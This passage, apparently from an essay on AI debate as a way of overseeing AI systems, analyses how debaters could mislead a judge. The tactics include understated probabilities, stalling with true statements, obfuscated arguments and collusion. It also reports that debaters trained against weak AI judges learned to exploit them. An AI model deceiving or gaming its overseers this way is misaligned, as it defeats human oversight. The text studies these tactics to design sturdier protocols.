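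Economists met the same difficulty in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each available option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit from lying in such a market.

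In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, and the market pays traders for improving on the current forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, nobody tests the solar forecast, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company picks solar. The trader then expects to earn 2/9 for the correction, and the company has made the worse investment.

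Othman and Sandholm pointed out the problem in 2010 for a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a market can reward truthful forecasts about every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. The proof considers two traders whose beliefs differ only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not choose. The score depends only on the other options, about which the traders agree, so any forecast has the same expected score for both. The same forecast is then best for both traders, but it can't be what both believe.

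Giving every option a positive chance of being chosen is necessary but not sufficient, because forecasters would still neglect the options that are rarely chosen. Dividing each score by the probability of choosing that option fixes this. If the decision maker picks an option with probability d and multiplies the usual score by 1/d, the expected score is d × (1/d) = 1 times the usual score, whatever d is, so a forecaster can't gain by making one option more likely than another.

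Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students would neglect questions that were unlikely to be graded. But if every question has some chance of being graded, and a question with a 5 percent chance counts twenty times as much when it is graded, the expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

The result covers only traders who consider nothing beyond the payment for their current forecast. A trader who expects to forecast again can mislead the others first and collect a larger payment for the correction later. This limit matters for debaters because they make many linked statements.

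### Recommendations and competing forecasters

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a decision maker who always follows an expert's recommendation instead of choosing at random, and who pays the expert according to the expert's prediction and the outcome. The paper proves that, besides an honest recommendation, the payment can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else makes the expert recommend options with predictable results. In the paper's example, an expert paid by the squared-error rule recommends a bad option with one certain outcome over the best option, which has several equally likely outcomes.

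A debater that helps choose which subclaims to debate would have a similar bias. Its unavoidable penalty is 0.16 for a subclaim with a probability of 0.2 but only about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. If only debated subclaims counted toward its penalty, it would prefer to debate those whose answers are almost certain, which are usually the least worth debating.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, so that the expert and the decision maker both want it to succeed. With several experts, no expert may hold a position that profits when the project fails. This restriction is hard to combine with a zero-sum debate, in which one debater gains whatever the other loses.

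*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. The decision maker takes the most favourable forecast it receives for each option, chooses the option that then looks best, and scores the forecasters against each other. Because one forecaster's gain is another's loss, honest forecasts can be optimal without any random choice. The earlier test over both debaters' numbers is similar, since it keeps C if either number makes C worth debating. However, the theorem requires the decision maker to see the result of the chosen option. If both debaters say 0.02, the judge drops C and sees no result that could show whether either was right.

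### Auditing dropped subclaims

For each subclaim, the two options are to debate it or drop it. Under the dropping rule, a probability below the cut-off is never tested, which violates the condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Random audits fix this by sending some dropped subclaims, say 5 percent, to a full debate anyway. The judge multiplies the penalty after an audit by 1/0.05 = 20 and leaves the penalty after an ordinary debate unchanged. A given number then carries the same average penalty whether or not it gets the subclaim dropped.

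It is easier to credibly promise a random audit than a random decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. They concede that nobody would believe the manager's promise to hire the slower developer occasionally, which is needed to keep the traders honest. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a related quantity instead, so that the decision maker can always take the option that looks best.

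An audit requires an extra debate but not a bad decision. For the hundred policies with an honest probability of 0.01, a 5 percent audit rate means five audits on average. These use 10 units, compared with 200 for debating every policy. If the audits happen before the judge decides, they also prevent about 4.5 units of expected harm.

These results apply to forecasters who care only about their scores, but a debater also wants to win. Suppose that getting C dropped is worth 1 unit of reward to the debater arguing for approval. The lie lowers that debater's score by 0.0324 if there is an audit, which happens 5 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.00162. To deter the lie, the judge has to multiply the score by 1/0.00162, or about 617.

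This multiplier of 617 is the product of 20, which makes up for the rarity of audits, and about 31, which makes accuracy matter enough compared with winning. Ordinary debates need only the 31. If the judge used 617 for both audits and ordinary debates, an honest debater who said 0.2 would expect to lose about 99 units in an ordinary debate. A liar who said 0.02 would expect to lose about 6, because most of its dropped subclaims would escape an audit. With 31 for ordinary debates and 617 for audits, the honest debater expects to lose 4.9 units and the liar 5.9, and the difference cancels the 1 unit gained by lying.

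Assuming a gain of 1 unit is pessimistic if a win is worth 1. With a reliable judge, a debater for approval who believes that C has a probability of 0.2 would win 80 percent of debates about it, so the debater gains only 0.2 by getting C dropped. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs, assuming that those beliefs are correct and that the debater always reports 0.02.

| Debater's belief about C | Gain in chance of winning | Cost of the lie if audited | Multiplier needed (5% audits) | Judge's expected loss from the lie |
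|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 1,111 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0324 | 123 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2304 | 43 | 43 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9604 | 21 | 90 |

A debater who knows that C is true has the most to gain from lying but is the easiest to deter. Deterring small misstatements takes enormous multipliers, but such misstatements harm the judge least, so a designer could reasonably leave some undeterred.

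### Noise and harsher penalties

High multipliers make the reward very noisy. With a multiplier of 617, a debater who said 0.02 loses about 0.25 units if an audit finds C false and 593 if it finds C true. An honest debater, for whom 0.02 was the correct probability, still gets the large penalty on one dropped subclaim in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred for a debater who said 0.02 when the correct probability was 0.2. The dishonest debater's extra penalty averages 1 unit per dropped subclaim, and training would need about 14,000 such subclaims before that average was twice its standard error.

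Rarer audits need higher multipliers, about 3,100 at an audit rate of 1 percent. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that the worst possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing an option approaches zero. It suggests setting the largest affordable payment first and calculating the smallest probability from it. In the base example, if training doesn't work with penalties above 100 units, the judge has to audit about 30 percent of dropped subclaims.

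The logarithmic rule that Barnes and Christiano chose is better suited to small probabilities. Under this rule, saying 0.02 instead of 0.2 adds about 0.30 to a debater's expected penalty before the multiplier is applied. A multiplier of 67 is therefore enough, and the largest penalty falls from 593 with squared error to 262. The advantage grows with the stakes. When the harm is 900, a debater might say 0.002 instead of 0.02, and deterring this takes a multiplier of about 62,000 with squared error but only about 710 with the logarithmic rule. However, a debater who says 0 and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so the protocol needs a minimum permitted probability.

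A simpler rule would charge the debater a flat fine whenever an audit finds that C was true after a low number got it dropped. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the debater for approval believes that C has probability q. Getting C dropped raises the debater's chance of winning by q, while a fine of F lowers its expected payoff by 0.05 × q × F. Both amounts are proportional to q, so q doesn't affect whether the debater gains by getting C dropped. A fine below 20 deters no lies, and a fine above 20 makes the debater want a debate even when the honest probability is 0.01.

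At exactly 20, the debater doesn't care whether the judge drops C. To address overstatements, the judge would have to give the debater arguing for approval a reward of 20 units whenever a high number got the policy blocked and an audit then finds that C was false. With that reward in place, even a small extra reward for accuracy makes a truthful number the debater's best report, and the largest reward is only slightly more than 20 units. Craig Boutilier developed a similar remedy in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) for experts who have their own preferences about the decision. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the decision maker compensates the expert for the loss from choosing an option the expert likes less.

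Compensation makes the payments smaller but doesn't produce more evidence. Audits would still find C true for only 1 percent of the subclaims that a debater dropped by saying 0.02 instead of 0.2, so debaters would still learn slowly from the audits during training.

Tax authorities also have to rely on reports that are expensive to check. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that a government that can observe income only at a cost should, in very general circumstances, audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports prove truthful. But a tax audit reveals the true income, which can be compared with the reported one. An audit of C reveals only whether C is true, not whether the stated probability was fair, so the judge can reward only accuracy over many cases.

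If the number of audits is limited, the judge can concentrate them where lies are most likely. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study how to divide a good among people who all want more of it when only some of their claims can be checked. The best scheme uses targeted random audits and distorts the shares somewhat. In a debate, the targets might be probabilities just below the cut-off. Every other dropped subclaim would still need some chance of an audit, and the judge would have to divide each penalty by that subclaim's own chance of being audited. Otherwise the debaters would learn to reduce their expected penalty by reporting 0.005 instead of 0.02.

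### Scoring against a fallible verdict

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* notes that a proper scoring rule works only if whoever applies it observes the outcome correctly. In an audit, the outcome is a judge's verdict, so the rule rewards the debater for predicting the verdict instead of the truth.

Suppose the judge errs 10 percent of the time in either direction. If C has a probability of 0.01, the judge will find it true in 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8 percent of debates. A debater who wants a good score will say 0.108, far above the cut-off of 0.022. Under this scoring rule, no debater would have a reason to state a probability low enough to get C dropped, even for an impossible effect.

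If the judge's error rate is known, the judge can undo this distortion by subtracting 0.1 from the stated number and dividing by 0.8. But the correction is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the judge actually errs 8 percent of the time instead of 10, the debater will say about 0.088, and the corrected probability will be below zero.

Errors that favour one debater do more damage. Suppose the debater for approval can persuade the judge that C is false in half the audits where C is true and in all the audits where it is false. If C has a 0.2 probability of being true, the judge finds it true only 10 percent of the time. A false report of 0.02 then has a lower expected penalty (0.0964) than an honest report of 0.2 (0.1).

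Something like this could happen in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it. It also cites a theoretical result that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Because audits are rare, the judge could use a panel or a slower investigation for them, though each audit would then take more than 2 units.

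### Penalising honest mistakes

A scoring rule penalises a wrong number whatever the reason for it, including sincere overconfidence. Recent measurements suggest this would happen often.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its chances at about 62 percent on average but settled only about 10 percent of the problems. The mean squared error of its forecasts was 0.351, while forecasting 10 percent every time would have given about 0.092. The difference of 0.26 is eight times the expected squared error added by saying 0.02 when the true probability is 0.2. A penalty designed to deter that lie would therefore penalize an honest forecaster this overconfident much more than it penalizes the liar.

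The sample makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because selecting problems with high forecasts also selects forecasts that are too high, as with the construction projects. The order of the forecasts was more useful than their size, since the model more often than not gave higher chances to the problems it went on to settle. A judge could use such a record to correct the numbers. But a debater who knew that the judge would divide every stated probability by six could multiply its own by six, so the correction works best for unintentional errors.

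Debate doesn't reliably make models less confident. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect. Neither stated a confidence below 60 percent, and models that defended their answer after criticism didn't become less confident. The models were also more likely to give way to a more confident opponent, which rewards overstating confidence. But in 577 cases, the first speaker was more than 90 percent confident in a wrong answer and the debate corrected it. This is some evidence that an audit can expose a confident mistake.

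Prasad and Nguyen found that models estimated their chance of winning more accurately when given a base rate. When models debated copies of themselves, telling them that this chance was exactly 50 percent lowered their average initial estimate from 64 to 50 percent. Showing the estimates to the opponent made almost no difference. A judge would therefore probably gain more from telling debaters how often similar harms occur than from making the debaters' probabilities public.

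Training can also improve stated confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained two small models with a logarithmic reward for stating high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Five copies of the same model then discussed each question over five rounds, taking account of one another's confidence. On difficult science questions not used in training, this raised one model's accuracy from 31.6 percent with ordinary debate to 35.2 percent, and the other's from 33.9 to 35.0 percent.

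These copies were cooperating, so none of them gained from misleading the others. The reward also required known answers, which dropped subclaims don't have. Designers could train debaters on settled questions before using them on open ones. This should reduce sincere overconfidence, but it would help less against a debater that can tell which subclaims nobody is likely to check.

Another option is to measure confidence without asking for it. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities that a model assigns to each word as it writes. It tested whether low probabilities could identify arguments with critical failures in debates about how to grade essays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.804 for the model that built the case and 0.634 for the one that criticised it. This could help a judge decide which dropped subclaims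 to audit, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the audit. If debaters' rewards depended on it, training might teach them to write false claims with confident wording.

Scoring the debaters against each other removes some of the penalty for honest error. If the true probability is 0.2 and they say 0.05 and 0.35, each has an extra expected penalty of 0.0225, and the two penalties cancel. But the penalties also cancel if both say 0.02, so neither debater loses points when an audit finds C true. To discourage a shared underestimate, the judge has to score each debater against the outcome as well as against the opponent.

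### Why audits can't score value weights

A debater can report the honest probability of 0.2 and still get C dropped by putting the harm at 8 instead of 90. Audits will find C true one time in five, as the debater reported, so the debater's expected penalty is the lowest possible. The verdict on C doesn't depend on the harm figure, so it can't reveal that the figure is false.

A debater can also pass an audit by splitting a question into parts and giving the true probability for each. In the chemical plant with one power supply, each safeguard fails with probability 0.3, so auditing the valve, the alarm and the pump in different cases would not expose the lie. The judge would have to audit the whole question of a leak, where the debater's number is 0.027, the true probability is 0.3, and the lie raises the debater's expected penalty by about 0.075.

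If audits penalize false probabilities but not false value weights, training will push a dishonest debater towards misstating the weights. The judge should therefore set the weights before introducing audits.

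## Letting the debaters or the judge choose the subclaim

A protocol doesn't need stated probabilities if one of the participants chooses what to debate next. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this question in 2019 while running experiments with human debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it before a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

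At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or complain that it was too vague to answer. In one exchange the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant, to stall, and added a new question to regain control. Judges struggled to remember which objections the debaters had answered, and in many debates the two sides ended up repeating their best points.

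It also mattered who chose how to break down the problem. A dishonest debater could choose a misleading breakdown and then say only true things within it. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that breakdown seemed to do worse than one who presented their own case.

So the team replaced free text with structured rounds. Both debaters write their cases at the same time, in two to four claims each, and then object to parts of the other's case. The debater who made the claim can concede an objection, which becomes part of the case, or challenge it. The next round is only about one challenged objection and the claim it attacks, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This stops an evasive debater from changing the subject within a round, but someone still has to choose which objection the next round will examine.

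### Three ways to pick

Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing the subclaim, so they let the dishonest debater choose it. They meant this to be a hard test, since an honest debater who can win under this rule should also win under one that favors the dishonest debater less.

In the base example, suppose the honest debater objects that C has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02, and that a minor cost figure is out of date. The dishonest debater will choose the cost figure. The honest debater can avoid this by raising only the objection about C. But if the dishonest debater objects that the benefit is 100 instead of 10, the honest debater can't concede that, and the next round may be about the benefit.

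Under the OpenAI rules this trick would backfire, because a debater who loses the round about the benefit loses the whole debate. A judge who instead corrects only the disputed number and compares the expected values again will still approve the policy, because nobody has examined C. Letting the dishonest side pick the subclaim is therefore much riskier when an aggregator produces the verdict.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano suggested having each debater propose a topic and choosing between the two at random. If the honest debater always proposes C, a single draw selects it half the time. With a judge who always settles C correctly, this reduces the expected loss caused by the false 0.02 from 18 to 9.

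The random draw has a weakness called looping. Whenever the dishonest debater wins the draw, it can ask the same question again, so the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands. Suppose every such pick sends the debate back to the start, and the honest debater needs five picks in a row to reach something the judge can check. With a fair coin, that takes 62 rounds on average, and if the honest debater needs ten in a row, it takes 2,046.

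Their remedy was the recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small amount of their score to choose the next topic. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both would, a random draw picks one of them.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and the fee for each choice is 0.05. A looper who can gain at most 1 can't profitably choose more than 20 times. But an honest debater would pay the entire value of a win in fees over the twenty rounds of the prime-counting example. A fee of 0.005 would reduce the honest debater's total to 0.1, but it would also let the looper choose 200 times. Refunding the winner's fees would help, because a looper usually expects to lose and an honest debater usually doesn't.

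But fees can discourage only empty repetition. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposed a different change to the scoring, partly to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. A commenter objected, and the author conceded, that if such a player always has another convincing reply, a human judge can't tell the honest outcome from the dishonest one anyway.

### A payment instead of a stated number

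Recursion payments can also avoid the false inputs to the value-of-information test. A debater who wants a subclaim examined only has to decide whether examining it will raise their chance of winning by more than the fee. If the fee is 0.05 and the debater expects a rise of 0.3, they pay it for an expected net gain of 0.25. They don't have to say how probable the subclaim is, and what the other debater says about it doesn't matter.

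In the base example, the debater for approval states a probability of 0.02, while the opponent believes it is 0.2. If nobody examines C, the judge approves and the opponent loses. If a reliable judge examines C, the opponent wins with probability 0.2, so giving up 0.05 to have it examined is worthwhile, and C is examined despite the lie.

Payments also discourage the opposite lie, which defeated the test that used both debaters' numbers. In that test, a debater arguing for rejection could force a hundred pointless debates by reporting 0.5 each time. With payments, that debater would give up 5 units of score to win about one debate in a hundred.

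The fee can reproduce the dropping rule using what the debaters believe instead of what they say. When the judge would approve without a debate, a reliable verdict on C gives the opponent a chance p of winning. If the fee is k/h, or about 0.022, the opponent pays it exactly when p·h is greater than k, which is the condition for keeping C. When the judge would reject without a debate, the verdict gives the debater for approval a chance 1 − p of winning, and the matching fee is k/b, or 0.2.

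A flat fee doesn't adjust to the stakes in this way, and it ignores the judge's mistakes:

| Situation | Rise in the opponent's chance of winning | Does the opponent pay 0.05? | Is the debate worth its cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has probability 0.2 | 0.20 | yes | yes (worth 8) |
| C has probability 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no (worth 0.9) |
| C has probability 0.01, but the harm is 900 | 0.01 | no | yes (worth 9) |
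| C has probability 0.01 and the judge errs 10 percent of the time | 0.108 | yes | no (worth 0) |

In the third row, the harm is ten times as large, but the opponent's chance of winning is the same, and a debater gets the same reward for preventing a disaster as for preventing a nuisance. The fee would have to fall to about 0.002. In the last row, the opponent's main reason to pay the fee is the chance that the judge will wrongly find C true. The fee has to be higher than the judge's error rate to prevent this, and if that rate is high, the fee will also deter some useful debates.

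Payments also fail when both debaters overlook the same thing, such as the chemical plant's shared power supply. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced debaters will cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case both could decline to pay.

### When nobody knows where the flaw is

Charging debaters a fee to choose the subclaim doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, even when the honest debater knows that the argument is wrong. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater will win with probability 0.9 if the judge sees the false step and 0.3 otherwise. A step picked at random is the false one with probability 0.01, so choosing a step raises the honest debater's chance of winning by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. That is about an eighth of the fee, so the honest debater doesn't pay.

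Lowering the fee to 0.005 would make it worth paying, but the first pick would still miss the flaw 99 times in 100. Finding the flaw would take about 50 picks on average. At 2 units per debate, that comes to about 100 units, more than the 90 that would be lost to a harmful policy.

The judge can't infer anything from a critic's unwillingness to pay for a search, either. A dishonest critic of a sound 100-step argument would also say that there must be a mistake somewhere and decline to pay.

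Barnes and Christiano illustrate this symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find the factors to know which. The dishonest debater can also say that one of the steps in the honest proof is wrong without knowing which.

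They don't think this case would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that mistakes in the short proof would be much easier to find than the factors. They are more worried about the physics puzzles, where the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the other side's argument is of this kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which makes it hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

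Their conclusion limits what the debaters can achieve by choosing the subclaim. A long argument can be trusted only if a random search would have found a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small enough or because it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. If the judge can check that many steps, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and have a trained model check them all. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists freedom from obfuscated arguments among the things a developer must establish, and relies for this on a newer protocol that assumes stability.

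### The judge's choice

A judge has no side to protect, so a judge who chooses the subclaim won't avoid C on purpose. But debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone. For the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano selected judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Such a judge may follow a dispute about buoyancy very well and still not know which of ten claims about an iceberg the answer depends on.

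If the judge makes up for this by using the debaters' probabilities, the false 0.02 gets C dropped, as it did under the dropping rule. A judge who ignores the debaters and guesses 0.02 makes the same mistake without anyone lying. The debate may not correct that guess, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. A judge's wrong belief could do more damage if the judge also chose the subclaims, because the choice could keep evidence against the belief out of the debate.

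But a judge can use what the debaters say without believing it. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who wants to accept it only if two facts justify it. The speaker knows both facts, but the listener can check only one and chooses which after hearing the speaker's claims.

In one of their examples, a worker who has had two earlier employers wants a new job. The worker's performance in each earlier job is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The new employer wants to hire the worker if the two numbers add up to at least 1, but has time to call only one of the earlier employers.

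An employer who ignores what the worker says will call either reference, hire if the number is at least 1/2, and be wrong a quarter of the time. The employer does better by letting the worker choose whom to call and hiring only if the number is at least 2/3. This rule is wrong a sixth of the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. The worker's choice is informative because anyone with one strong reference will point to it. The higher standard makes up for the fact that the employer always hears about the worker's better job.

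Sometimes the listener should choose at random. Suppose a lawyer argues that a suspect should be released because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one witness. As with the three safeguards at the chemical plant, the two facts matter only in combination, so the judge can't tell from one account whether the witnesses agree. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts with equal probability, the best rule is to have the lawyer report both accounts, pick a witness by coin toss, and release the suspect if that part of the report is true. The judge is then wrong 5 percent of the time. Without the coin toss, the lowest possible error rate is 9 percent.

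Some error is unavoidable. Suppose a job requires good work in both of two earlier positions, and the employer can make one phone call to ask about one of them. A worker who did well only in that position can look the same as a worker who did well in both. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the error probabilities for three workers, one good in both positions, one good only in the first and one good only in the second, must add up to at least 1. Yet with two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time overall. The employer can reject everyone if few workers are qualified, and can check a position at random if many are, which catches at least half of the unqualified ones.

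Their listener checks a claim that the dropping rule would assume is true. The case for approval depends on the claim that C has a probability of only 0.02. Under the rule, that low probability means C isn't worth debating. The listener instead treats the claim as a reason to look at C, and accepts the request only if the check supports it. A judge without any expertise could do the same by asking each debater which claim their case most depends on and having the debaters argue about that one.

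The comparison is imperfect, since checking a reference gives the true number, while a debate about C gives a verdict that may be mistaken. The listener also knows from the start how the two facts determine the right decision, whereas a debate judge has to rely on an aggregator for this, applied to a list that a debater wrote. But a debate has an opponent who could tell the judge which claim to look at, and the model does not.

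In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) obtained a more optimistic result for a listener who can check one dimension of what the speaker knows. In many cases, random checks let the listener learn everything, and in some of these the speaker can set the probability of each check. Whether full learning is possible depends on how the speaker's reward varies with the listener's belief. It is possible if the reward is submodular, meaning that looking good in one dimension adds less when the speaker already looks good in another. It is impossible if the reward is strictly supermodular, meaning that looking good in one dimension adds more in that case. A reward that depends on a single yes-or-no decision, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model and in the policy example, is not in the class that lets the listener learn everything.

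### Does it matter who chooses?

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested Glazer and Rubinstein's ideas on 192 students. A sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver earned a point for accepting a hand worth at least 11 or rejecting a weaker one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Before deciding, the receiver saw one of the cards. In half the sessions the receiver chose which one, and in the other half the sender did.

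Receivers made the right decision 78.2 percent of the time when they chose the card and 76.7 percent when the sender did, which is not a significant difference. Senders often lied, reporting fewer than a fifth of the weak hands truthfully. But because they were self-interested, their choice of card was predictable. They showed the higher card 96 percent of the time, so a receiver who saw a low card could conclude that the other was probably no higher.

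Receivers who could choose did so less consistently, checking the higher of two claims only 65 percent of the time. If they had always checked the higher claim, and accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and the checked card was as claimed and at least 7, they would have been right 84.8 percent of the time. Even if they had picked the card by coin toss and accepted every good-hand claim that survived the check, they would have been right 79.2 percent of the time. Control over the check therefore helped receivers little when they had no good rule for using it.

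These receivers knew that the two cards counted equally and that nothing else mattered. A judge in a debate would probably do worse, because a debater can hide which subclaims matter. The sender also had no opponent to expose a lie, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well a judge would choose after hearing both sides.

### Experiments with judges

Evidence from actual debates is more limited. Before it adopted structured rounds, the OpenAI team tried more capable judges who could interact with the debaters. Barnes and colleagues report that these debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. They give no accuracy figure for these sessions, but the failure suggests that letting judges ask questions isn't enough when a debater can avoid answering.

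Michael and colleagues returned to debates with human judges in 2023. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* cites their work and two 2024 studies as evidence that judges may become more accurate when better models take part.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI systems argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19 before human judges, some with mainstream views and some sceptical. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, while consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for one answer, lowered it by 1.3 percent. Language models that role-played particular kinds of people were more accurate after debate than the human judges, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

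These results are encouraging for debate, but they come from comparing two opponents with a single adviser, so they don't show whether a judge would choose subclaims well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also compares whole methods, examining whether debate gives a weaker model a better basis for rewarding a stronger one's answers than consultancy or the answer alone. To test the judge's choice, researchers would have to keep the debates and number of rounds the same and change only who picks the next subclaim. They would also have to record how often the decisive subclaim came up, since a judge can reach the right verdict for unrelated reasons.

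A weak judge who was free to choose any topic might also introduce new errors by imagining a problem that neither debater had raised and spending the rounds on it. The OpenAI rules prevent this by allowing recursion only into objections that one debater raises and the other challenges. The judge could choose freely among these objections without adding to them, but the debate would then never examine a mistake that both debaters share.

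### Stalling with true statements

A debater can use up the judge's time without lying, no matter who chooses the topics. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a simplified model where every argument truthfully reveals one feature of the world. The judge updates correctly on each feature but can take in only a fixed number of them, and doesn't account for the debaters selecting what to reveal.

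If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, the honest debater can reveal all of them and the judge gets it right. With one more feature, the judge is completely wrong in the worst case. Some questions also favour one side from the start. For example, the honest debater needs ten turns to show that ten conditions all hold, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.

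The dishonest debater can make the shortage worse by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Before anyone mentions them, the two have no effect on the judge's estimate. Once the judge hears about the problem alone, the honest side's case fails, and the honest debater has to use a turn to explain the solution. Some problems take several turns to answer. If the honest debater has ten turns and needs four for the main case, four distractions that each take two turns to answer will leave only two.

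Under the dropping rule, a single distraction can decide the debate. Suppose the policy in the base example is harmless, and the debater for rejection truthfully reveals a rare defect that causes the harm unless an equally rare safeguard is in place. The safeguard is in place, but the judge assigns that a probability of only 0.01. Checking for the safeguard then appears to be worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, far below the cost of 2, so the rule drops that subclaim and the judge rejects a good policy.

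A judge who chose the topics by the same estimate would make the same mistake. A recursion payment works better here because the honest debater knows about the safeguard. If the judge is reliable, a payment of 0.05 raises that debater's chance of winning from 0 to nearly 1. The earlier test over both debaters' numbers would also keep the question, since the honest debater would say the safeguard is certainly there.

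Payments are less effective against a long series of distractions. If raising a distraction takes one paid turn and answering it takes two, the honest debater pays twice as much as the staller. Refunding the winner's fees would compensate an honest debater who wins, but it wouldn't restore the turns used on answers.

Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that a judge can check without knowing the subject. In their model, the debater who argues second has an advantage, and the minimum possible error in the result grows with the effect of reversing the order. A judge could therefore repeat the debate with the order reversed and distrust both verdicts if the winner changes. This test would not reveal a crux that the debaters left out both times.

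## Letting one debater estimate and the other choose

The debater who states the probability of C has an incentive to misstate it, because that debater also gains when nobody checks it. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, splits these two roles between opponents. One debater, the prover, answers the main question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the number is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round.

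The protocol has no value-of-information test and no rule for dropping anything. In earlier recursive debates, the critic had to point to the flaw in an argument. Here the critic is the estimator, and the prover has to point to a flaw in the estimator's numbers, so the estimator can admit that it doesn't know where the argument's mistake is and still win.

### Rounds and rewards

The designers first choose the number of splits, d, and a number ρ that limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its subclaims. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol randomly draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and gives the prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

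In each round after that, the prover says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, conditional on the answers to the ones before it. The protocol draws a yes or no for every subclaim from these probabilities, and the aggregator combines the draws into an answer to the current claim. The prover earns

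ρ^(−k) × s × (answer − p)

where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and s is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The round number k counts down from d. The reward pays the prover for spotting that the estimator's new numbers contradict its old one. After the last split, k is 0 and a human judges the chosen subclaim, so the answer no longer comes from the estimator's own numbers. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the largest possible rewards are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

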